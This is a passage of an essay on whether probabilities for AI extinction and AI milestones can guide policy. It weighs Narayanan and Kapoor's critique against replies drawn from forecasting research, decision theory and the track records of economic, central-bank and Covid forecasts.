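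One group may have understood the question better, so the wide disagreement doesn't prove that every estimate is bad. But a government would need a way to tell which group that was, and neither group could convince the other.

Another reason for doubt is that the public's estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal cites the institute's survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by AI was 2% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to numbers they have just seen or are used to seeing in that format.

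One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker effect on the participants could change an estimate tenfold.

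### Whether a track record could expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is no reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain his probability of AI extinction. They say that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record should not make anyone take the alien forecast more seriously. They also argue that even if forecasting skill did carry over, we couldn't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates rare risks.

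Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, here called Fay and Gus, who know the true chance of every event they forecast. These chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Fay always reports the true chance. Gus does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower. Fay is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that she would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of a better average score than Gus. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

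Write ε for Gus's minimum, 0.01, and *p* for the true chance. Fay and Gus give different answers only when *p* is below ε. On those questions, Gus's expected score is worse than Fay's by

$$\text{Logarithmic: } p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad\quad \text{Brier: } (\varepsilon - p)^2$$

Averaged over all the questions, including the 99% on which they agree, Fay's advantage *d* is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. That is 0.000025 and 0.0000003 per question. Luck can easily hide such a small advantage. If *V* is the variance of the difference between their scores on a single question, which measures how much luck moves it, the number of questions Fay needs is about

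$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times V}{d^2}$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 95% chance on a bell curve.

*N* now depends on *V*. Narayanan and Kapoor have Fay and Gus answer different sets of questions, so one of them may get harder questions by chance. *V* is then 0.5 under the logarithmic score and 0.078 under the Brier score. But forecasters in a tournament can answer the same questions. Fay and Gus would then give the same answer to 99 questions out of 100 and get the same score on them whatever happened, so luck on those questions would not affect the difference between their scores. *V* falls to about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 under the Brier score, and *N* falls with it.

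| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate it | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for each forecaster, from the formula | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same for both | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same for both, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures differ from the formula's because they kept only the powers of ε and dropped the constants. The real numbers in the last row would be somewhat higher, because only a handful of the rare events would happen and a bell curve fits so few events poorly. Still, about a thousand well-chosen questions would be enough, whereas they thought it would take a hundred million or more.

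Gus's exaggeration is also mild. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and that larger error is easier to detect. Suppose this forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right for each, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the forecasts would already look doubtful.

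Researchers could therefore test whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general. The employee who commented under the announcement wrote that hardly anyone had studied forecasts of low probabilities and that the institute had begun a project on them. However, someone who accurately judges the odds of dam failures and record floods may still judge AI badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion may still hold after the correction, but it then depends on their point about elections and aliens, and the scoring argument adds little.

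### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are inflated. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Each group then hears its own views repeated. The tournament's report offers some support for this. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading danger to humanity. This may help explain why the experts gave higher figures, but it is a weaker reason to think that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too high.

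Modesty can also make an estimate too high. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within fifty years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages high answers because it imposes an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They infer that someone with a range in mind should report the higher end. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the mean of the range. Someone torn evenly between 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5% rather than 1%. Given their doubts, 0.5% is also the right figure for them to bet on, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

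Other errors lower the estimates. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks he probably erred by ignoring how much success at one stage raises the chance of success at the next. Forecasters who break an AI catastrophe into a chain of steps can make the same mistake. People also tend to assume that the future will resemble the present. With errors in both directions and no way to measure them, nobody can say whether an estimate of 3% should be 30% or 0.03%.

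### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, published a reply in August 2024, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers.

She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, goes up only to 10.2%. The size of each change reflects how much that person had expected an attack.

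The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, however. If he thought there was a 1% chance of an attack that would raise his estimate to one in a thousand, his initial estimate should have been at least 1% of that, or one in 100,000. In a way this helps Hickman's case, since nobody would have spotted the inconsistency if the sceptic had just called the risk "negligible".

Hickman also sees value in watching an estimate change over time. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined answer was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspapers and politicians meanwhile gave conflicting verdicts that a reader could not easily combine. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, makes a similar case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about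 existential risks*, where he says he wants a record of how people's beliefs about these risks change.

The Ukraine forecasters, though, could watch an army gather on the border and would know the answer within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that we get very little evidence of this kind about AI extinction. Hickman would look for it in nearer events, such as a Chinese seizure of Taiwan's chip factories, and would put less trust in people who keep being surprised by AI progress. That seems sensible, but near events may not show which side is right about extinction. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

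Hickman shows that probabilities help people to argue and to notice what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this, since they object only to governments basing policy on the numbers. On policy, Hickman says that officials should care less about the exact figures than about which events would come before a catastrophe and how much risk they are willing to accept. But an official who accepts a 0.1% risk still needs to know whether the risk is above or below that.

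### Who has to prove what

If forecasts of extinction are unreliable, they can't show that the risk is low either. A reader named Hickman raised this in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which ends by calling restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Hickman asks by how much. We can know that something raises a risk without knowing how big the risk is, as with removing the brakes from a car. But Narayanan and Kapoor still need an argument that restrictions would raise the risk, and they left it for a later essay.

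Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to giving a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They comment that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. They don't say they believe this figure, but the remark suggests they have a rough idea of what a low risk would be.

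Narayanan and Kapoor reply that advocates of restrictions have a greater burden of proof than their opponents, because they use high estimates to justify limiting people's freedom. The advocates must therefore defend those estimates and answer the charge of bias. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They would want to examine low estimates just as closely if people ever used them to justify restrictions.

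This is a reasonable rule for deciding when a state may coerce people, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is. It also treats leaving AI companies alone as the neutral choice. If the risk is substantial, those companies are endangering people who never agreed to it, and a reasonable person can reject the belief that they are safe. Governments already stop dangerous activities before anyone has been hurt, but they usually have some evidence of the danger first. The dispute is over how much evidence they should need when the possible harm is this large.

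Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the problem by recommending policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who raised the first objection asks that these policies also help if the risk is high. A policy could pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test and still be far too weak for a high risk.

### Milestones and "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to use forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on a set of tasks or its effects on the economy. These events are common enough for forecasters to build a track record. Preparing for job losses also restricts people less than banning a technology, so governments need less proof to justify it.

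Choosing a milestone that matters is difficult. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate, but thought exam results were such a poor guide to real work that it meant little for policy. They would rather measure how people do their jobs with AI's help, or forecast changes in the labour market and military spending on AI.

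Anyone who accepts forecasts of AI milestones must also accept an upper limit on the probability of extinction. If there is a 30% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist by 2050, the chance that such AI has caused extinction by then can't be more than 30%. How far the risk falls below that limit depends on what happens once such AI exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor found the tournament's reasoning weakest on that question.

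The two have since set out their own view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they are expanding into a book. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" technologies in their sense. Narayanan summarises the argument in slides of the same title. He expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, and on catastrophic risks he writes, "We have work to do but we're on track."

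These are also forecasts, though without probabilities. "Over decades" conflicts with Lifland and colleagues' expectation of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if such a system would soon have large effects. "On track" is a judgement about the level of catastrophic risk, and a sceptic could ask Narayanan for the same justification he and Kapoor ask of others.

He advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Better defences against cyberattacks and disease would help whether the risk from AI is large or tiny, so resilience meets the pair's standard. Diffusion is harder to defend on that standard. It brings benefits sooner if AI is safe, and may help people learn to manage it, but it could leave society dependent on systems it can't control. Whether to promote diffusion depends partly on how likely that dependence is.

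## The argument for giving numbers anyway

An official deciding how far to rely on AI will act on some view of the odds, even if she never states it. Ramsey's argument from bets, in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, starts from the same idea. Later writers added practical reasons for stating the odds.

### A bet that loses whatever happens

Suppose Clare will buy or sell tickets that pay £1 if a prediction about the automated coder comes true, at whatever price matches her belief. She prices "it arrives by the end of 2028" at 30p, "it arrives between 2029 and 2032" at 30p, and "it arrives by the end of 2032" at 50p. Each price looks sensible by itself, but the last ticket pays out exactly when one of the other two does, so it should cost 60p.

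A bookmaker who notices this sells her the two 30p tickets and buys the 50p ticket from her. Clare loses 10p whatever happens.

| Automated coder arrives | Clare collects | Clare pays out | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | £1 | £1 | −10p |
| Between 2029 and 2032 | £1 | £1 | −10p |
| Later or never | £0 | £0 | −10p |

If she had priced the last ticket at 70p, the bookmaker would have made every trade in the opposite direction, and she would still have lost 10p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that a person is open to a Dutch book if and only if their prices break the rules of probability. De Finetti called prices that obey the rules *coherent*.

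Forecasters make mistakes like Clare's. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts assigned a higher probability to AI mattering as much as agriculture by 2040 than their own dates for AGI seem to support. Readers can spot this tension only because the experts gave numbers.

The argument depends on Clare's willingness to trade, since she can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, wonders whether any financier has ever felt obliged to take one side of every bet. Some philosophers also deny that a degree of belief determines what a rational person must pay for a ticket, a view Pettigrew (2018) discusses in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*.

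King argues for refusing with a story from *Guys and Dolls*. The gambler Sky Masterson remembers his father warning him that a man would one day show him a sealed deck of cards and offer to bet that the jack of spades would jump out and squirt cider in his ear. His father told him not to take the bet, because he would end up with an ear full of cider.

The father's advice is good, but it is about the man offering the bet. Nobody offers that bet unless he has rigged the deck, so the offer is evidence that he has. Masterson can think it absurdly unlikely that an ordinary card will squirt cider and still refuse the bet. Someone who declines to bet on AGI with the head of an AI company may also be worried about what the other side knows.

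We can find someone's probability that AGI will arrive by 2040 without asking her to bet against an opponent. We can offer her a free choice between £100 if AGI arrives by then and £100 if a ball drawn at random from a bag of 100 is red. If only one ball is red, she may well choose the AGI prize, and if 99 are red, she will probably choose the bag. Her probability, as a percentage, is the number of red balls at which she doesn't mind which prize she gets.

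King could side with Keynes and reply that there may be no such number, because she might be sure of her choice at 5 red balls and at 80 but have no idea which to choose at 35. The betting argument can't rule this out, because it shows only that people who give exact numbers should make them consistent with each other.

### Savage's omelette

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) starts from a person's choices and does not require a bookmaker. In Savage's example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away.

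Savage then lays down rules for consistent preferences. One is that they can't be circular, so a man who prefers the bowl to the saucer and the saucer to the bin can't prefer the bin to the bowl. Another is the *sure-thing principle*. A businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it without waiting for the result.

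Savage proved from these rules and a few others that a consistent person, even one with no data on how often eggs are rotten, chooses as though he had a probability for every state of the world and a value for every consequence, and always took the option with the highest average value.

Suppose the cook values each egg in the omelette at 1 and would give up half an egg to avoid washing a saucer. Compared with using the saucer, breaking the egg straight into the bowl gains him 0.5 if it is good and loses him 4.5 if it is rotten. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of a rotten egg is 10%. A cook who uses the bowl is therefore acting as though the chance is at most 10%, even if he never thought of a number.

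Saying "I don't know" doesn't get a minister out of a decision, because waiting is also a choice. Her ministry might be able to spend £1 billion on retraining now, which would save £5 billion if AI caused mass unemployment within ten years and nothing otherwise. If it waits, it is acting as though the chance of mass unemployment is at most 20%. This inference is rough, since the minister may be waiting only so that her successor has to fund the retraining, and it gives only an upper limit.

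Savage did not think anyone could run a whole life this way. It would mean listing every possible plan and every state of the world in advance, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan like this. People have to choose a small world simple enough to think through, and he could give no precise rules for choosing it.

Binmore complains that modern economists ignore this limit and apply the theory everywhere. As he reads Savage, the rules apply only after a person has imagined each piece of news she might receive, asked what she would then believe, and adjusted her gut feelings until all the answers agree. Scientists can't meet that condition, since nobody could have expected Newton to allow for the discovery that speeds close to that of light don't simply add up.

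The ministry's choice is small enough for the theory, with two options and two outcomes. But the theory doesn't settle whether those are the right outcomes. AI might destroy jobs and create others that the retraining courses don't teach, in which case the £5 billion saving would not be available. Savage leaves the choice of outcomes to judgement and experience, and so do Kay and King.

### Ellsberg's urns

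In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg published a problem for the theory that arises even in a small world. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but you aren't told how many of each. You win £100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second. They also prefer the first urn when the bet is on black. If their choices reflect probabilities, they think red and black are each less than 50% likely to be drawn from the second urn. But those two probabilities have to add up to 100%, so no probabilities fit both choices.

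Savage could say that these people are making a mistake and would correct it once they saw it. Binmore recounts how Savage himself gave inconsistent answers to a puzzle about lotteries set by the French economist Maurice Allais, and changed them when someone pointed this out. But Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to stick to their choices about the urns even after reflection. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues more generally that experiments in which people break Savage's rules count against his case for those rules, although many theorists had thought the experiments irrelevant.

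Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied that a player who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever is in it. Anyone who pays extra for the first urn is therefore wasting money. This works because the player can choose either colour. A government that would suffer from mass unemployment can't toss a coin to decide whether to suffer or benefit from it, so it has more reason to care how reliable its odds are.

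In his post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that the same probability can go with very different amounts of knowledge. He gives a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, to a coin he thinks is biased in a direction he doesn't know, and to an unknown process whose results someone has secretly sorted into "heads" and "tails". In his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

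New evidence affects the two probabilities differently. Suppose each coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The chance of another head is still 50% for the coin known to be fair. For the other coin, it rises to 75% if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start. Someone planning around a 50% probability would want to know which kind it is, but published AI probabilities often reach people without that information. Some forecasters use ranges to convey it.

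Alexander also says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This doesn't follow from his coin example. He can say 50% for the unknown process there because somebody has hidden which side is which, so he has no reason to favour either. The meaning of "AI destroys the world" isn't hidden, and a person who divides the future into destruction, paradise and something in between could use the same reasoning to get a third. Alexander doesn't dwell on this case, since everybody knows something relevant, such as that the world has survived every technology so far. What probability they should give after weighing that knowledge is a matter of judgement.

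### What "likely" means

In 1951 American intelligence officers warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, later asked 23 NATO officers to put numbers on similar phrases, and their answers also varied widely.

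Chivers (2020), a science writer who reviewed *Radical Uncertainty* for UnHerd, was alarmed to find Kay and King recommending words like "likely". A pundit who calls a recession likely can't be shown to be wrong, because he may have meant 10% or 90%. Alexander makes a similar point about space travel. People will probably not reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but it would be odd to describe both chances with the same word. A space agency would also plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance, though both could be called "unlikely".

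Chivers also discusses the bin Laden raid. Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 30% to 95% that bin Laden was in the house, and Kay and King praise Obama for setting the numbers aside and making a decision. Chivers replies that Pakistan has about 32 million households, so if bin Laden was in the country, a random house had about a one in 32 million chance of being his. An analyst can start there and raise the figure for each sighting or odd delivery. Chivers is right that this can be done, but nearly all of the increase from one in 32 million to 30% or 95% comes from judging how much the evidence should count, which the advisers disagreed about.

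Chivers has a stronger reply to Kay and King's claim that forecasts of well-defined events leave no room for the unexpected. He points to a forecast of Bolivia's 2020 presidential election that gave the four main candidates 31%, 27%, 23% and 16% and kept 3% for anything else. The pandemic then delayed the vote by more than five months and the candidate on 27% withdrew, but Luis Arce, the candidate on 31%, won. The forecasters didn't need to foresee everything that would happen before the vote. We can't tell from one election whether 3% was the right amount to reserve.

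Kay and King say the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years is "I don't know". Chivers counts about two such crises in the past century and starts with an estimate of 20%. With a looser definition, he might have counted four and started with 40%. His figure is rough, but a bank needs some estimate to decide how much capital to hold, and readers can see what he counted and dispute it.

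Chivers suspects that he and the two economists have met different people. He spends his time among journalists who avoid committing themselves, while they know financiers who trust their models too much. AI has attracted many people of both kinds.

### Tetlock's tournaments

Most of the evidence that people can put useful numbers on world affairs comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, though his first results were discouraging. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected about 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, on questions such as whether a ruling party would keep power or a country's debt would grow. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that their forecasts were, on average, about as accurate as giving every possible answer the same chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better.

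Tetlock's next project went much better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament between five university-based teams. His team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Over four years they faced about 500 questions, most of them about events between a month and a year away. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in groups, and gave some of them about an hour's training in probability, which improved their accuracy by roughly 10%. They then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records.

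In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. The researchers called the best 2% of each year's volunteers superforecasters, and about 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later. If they had just been lucky, nearly all of them would have fallen out of that group.

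Chivers adds that superforecasters beat CIA analysts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), attribute part of that lead to a better method of combining forecasts.

Accuracy fell as the events got further away, though superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were still more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. He and Gardner know of no evidence that anyone can forecast anything beyond the very obvious in politics or economics ten years ahead.

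Slow-moving subjects may be an exception. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reviewed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

Forecasting what AI will be able to do by next December is within the time range these tournaments tested, though the subject is different. Forecasting AGI by 2050 is far outside that range. Forecasts for 2030 fall in between, in the years over which Tetlock's political experts were losing their advantage over guesswork. AI may be easier or harder to forecast than politics, and the tournament results don't show which. The tournaments also used only questions with clear answers, which Kay and King would call puzzles.

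### What rounding loses

Precise probabilities such as 23% can be more accurate than rounded ones, even though they can sound more precise than any forecaster could be. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from Tetlock's tournament and rounded them to match common verbal scales, including the seven-step scale that American intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate under different scoring rules, and the loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme forecasts or on questions that were about to resolve.

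The forecaster's skill mattered too. Tetlock and Gardner report that when Barbara Mellers, who helped lead the project, rounded superforecasters' answers to the nearest 5%, the answers became less accurate. Ordinary volunteers' answers lost little accuracy even when she rounded them to the nearest 20%.

How much rounding worsens a forecast depends on the probability being rounded. If events that a forecaster calls 23% likely do happen 23% of the time, her expected Brier score is 0.177. Rounding to 20% adds 0.03², or 0.0009, which is about half of one percent. If she rounds 2% to 10%, she adds 0.0064 to an expected score of 0.0196, making it a third worse. Using words instead of numbers does the most harm to forecasts of rare events, because "very unlikely" can mean either one in ten or one in a thousand.

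This is good evidence against making skilled forecasters use vague words for questions about the coming year. It does not show that the digits carry information in a forecast of AGI by 2050, or in the 18.3% average for catastrophe in the AI Impacts survey, because rounding loses information only if the forecast contained some to begin with.

### A consistent number can still be wrong

Binmore imagines a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. If she bets as though red had a 70% chance and all other results together had 30%, her probabilities satisfy Savage's rules just as the casino's do, but she will steadily lose money.

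Alexander has a better argument for taking some numbers seriously. Samotsvety, a group of leading forecasters, might put the chance that a president will be impeached at 17%. Their forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters would give a similar figure, and the figure changes with the news. An oil trader who used it would make more money than one who picked a number at random. If a critic still refuses to call it a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

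Alexander then gives a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy humanity before 2100. But the 17% was useful for reasons other than the word used for it, and those reasons are weaker for the 20%. Nobody can check whether forecasts of extinction are calibrated, and the 2022 tournament showed that good forecasters do not converge on a figure. The estimate can still change with the news, though no one has shown that it changes by the right amount. Alexander grants that people should hold AI probabilities more lightly than other probabilities, but still thinks a number is the clearest way to state a lightly held belief.

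Alexander also defends quoting other people's numbers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and Alexander compares citing this to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, a listener learns from an expert's conclusion that there are arguments worth looking up. Quoting Bengio's 20% makes his view clear, but that view has weaker support than the climatologists' conclusion, because climatologists have a tested physical theory and largely agree with one another.

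Kay and King are therefore wrong to call such numbers meaningless. Bengio may give one, but it should fit his other beliefs. Ramsey and Savage can't show that his 20% is closer to the truth than someone else's 2%, because both can be coherent. To choose between them, a listener needs evidence about AI or a record of well-calibrated forecasts on similar questions.

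## Why economic and epidemic forecasts failed, and whether the causes carry over

Economists and epidemiologists have a long record of forecasts that were checked against outcomes, which AGI forecasters lack. Much of that record is poor, and Kay and King rely on it when they argue against putting probabilities on unknowable futures. How much it counts against AI forecasts depends on why the earlier forecasts failed.

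### Missed recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared the average of private economists' growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened 153 times, or in about 12% of the country-years they studied. In April of the year before each recession, the average forecast predicted a fall in output in only five of the 153 cases. By October of the recession year itself, the average forecast still missed 35.

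The International Monetary Fund did about as badly. Its forecasts from April of the year before missed 147 of the recessions. Forecasters noticed trouble coming and cut their figures, but by too little. In April of the year before, private forecasts for recession years were on average 5.9 percentage points too high, and a year later they were still 2 points too high.

Economists may have failed to predict recessions because they lacked information, or because they feared that a false alarm would hurt their reputations more than a correct warning would help. An and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because forecasters also underestimated booms. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference to the results. Loungani and Hites Ahir report on VoxEU that forecasters also failed in earlier periods, and that the pattern holds under a stricter definition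 of recession.

However, each forecast gave only a single growth figure. An economist who expects 2% growth may also see a 15% chance of recession, and a recession would not prove her wrong. If we score the April forecasts as if each had given recession a probability of either 0 or 100%, their average Brier score is 0.119 (lower is better). Never predicting a recession would have scored 0.117, and giving a 12% chance every time would have scored 0.103. The comparison is unfair to the economists, who never claimed to be certain, and nobody in 1992 knew that the recession rate would be about 12%. But it shows that a probability can be useful even when nobody can tell which years will be bad.

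### Ranges that were too narrow

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a survey that asks economists to divide 100% probability among ranges, such as growth of 1–2% or 2–3%. Campbell and Moore, at the University of California, Berkeley, checked 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the economists were on average 53% confident of having picked the right range but were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two thirds of the time.

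The economists were too confident, but they did not lean towards good or bad news. According to the blogger Gaskell, the more experienced ones were right more often but also more confident, which cancelled out the benefit.

Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, tested the same survey differently in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). For each forecast of growth or inflation, he divided the economist's squared error by the variance implied by the economist's probabilities. If the economists had judged their uncertainty correctly, this ratio should average 1. For forecasts between one and two years ahead, it averaged between 2 and 4.

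Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the economists' ranges should have been between 1.4 and 2 times as wide. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that an economist expects to contain the outcome 90% of the time would contain it only 59–76% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, Del Negro found that the ranges were, if anything, slightly too wide. His estimates are imprecise, and for inflation they are consistent with no overconfidence.

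An overly narrow range is a calibration error, which people can correct without giving up probabilities. A reader who knows Campbell and Moore's results can treat an economist's 53% as closer to 23%. Kay and King could reply that this correction assumes future errors will resemble past ones. A correction based on the calm years before 2008 would have been too small for 2020. This is a good reason to widen ranges further when the economy is changing, but a range that is still somewhat too narrow may be better than a single figure.

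### The Bank of England's fan charts

In 1996, when King was its chief economist, the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart. Coloured bands spread out from the latest figure, and the Bank expected inflation to stay inside the fan 90% of the time. In October 2022 inflation passed 11%, against a target of 2%. The following year the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

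Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank's record since 2015 with those of six other central banks and outside forecasters. The Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate in the past few years, but so had the others'. He mainly blamed shocks that hardly anyone had predicted, such as the pandemic and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Forecasting for monetary policy*, a study from January 2025, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks.

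Some of the problems were the Bank's own. Its staff worked with outdated software and a main economic model with serious shortcomings. They tended to make each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, and used their own judgement to cover over the model's faults. Bernanke warned that these habits could hide a change in the economy. The forecasters in the recession study also revised their figures too slowly.

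He recommended scrapping the fan charts because they had weak conceptual foundations and the public paid them little attention. He wanted the Bank instead to describe the main risks in words, publish its record of past errors, and show *scenarios*, which are forecasts of what would happen under different assumptions, such as higher oil prices.

The Bank promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations. In November 2025 its governor, Bailey, presented a new format with detailed scenarios alongside the usual central forecast (*Monetary Policy Press Conference*, 2025). Michael McMahon, a former Bank economist, doubted that the Bank could keep this up without updating its forecasting process (Moore, *BOE Needs To Update Forecasts For New Scenarios*).

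Early in 2026 the Bank of England expected inflation to fall back close to 2%. Then conflict in the Middle East caused another shock by disrupting energy supplies. In its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April, the Bank put inflation at 3.3% in March and said it would probably be higher later in the year. The report contained only scenarios, with no central forecast. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets interest rates, says in the speech *Central reservations* that the Bank had left out its central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020.

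This gives Kay and King some support, since scenarios are close to the stories they recommend. But a family with a mortgage can't learn from a scenario how likely it is, and the committee still has to choose one interest rate. In choosing, it gives some scenarios more weight than others, whether or not it publishes the weights. Publishing past forecast errors, as Bernanke proposed, would also let readers work out how wide a range of outcomes to expect.

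Taylor defends the Bank's earlier forecasts as conditional on energy prices following the path that markets expected. The Bank has since found that unforeseen changes in energy prices and other global factors explain much of its worst error. This suggests that its account of how energy prices feed into inflation was reasonably good, but the forecast still misled people who had planned around it.

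### Covid forecasts

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2022) collects bad predictions from the first months of the pandemic. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, for example, warned that more than 23,000 people could die within a month if the state of Georgia lifted its restrictions. After Georgia lifted them, 896 people died.

The ranges were too narrow here as well. Cripps, Tanner and colleagues tested a model from the University of Washington that influenced the US government. For each state, the model gave a range that was supposed to contain the next day's death count 95% of the time. In the model's first version, the actual count fell outside the range as much as 70% of the time.

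Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner blame failed forecasts on poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and a lack of openness, among other things. They still want forecasters to use probabilities, giving a full probability distribution instead of a single figure, and to keep checking their models against results. We can't tell from their list of failures how often forecasts failed, because they chose the cases after seeing the outcomes.

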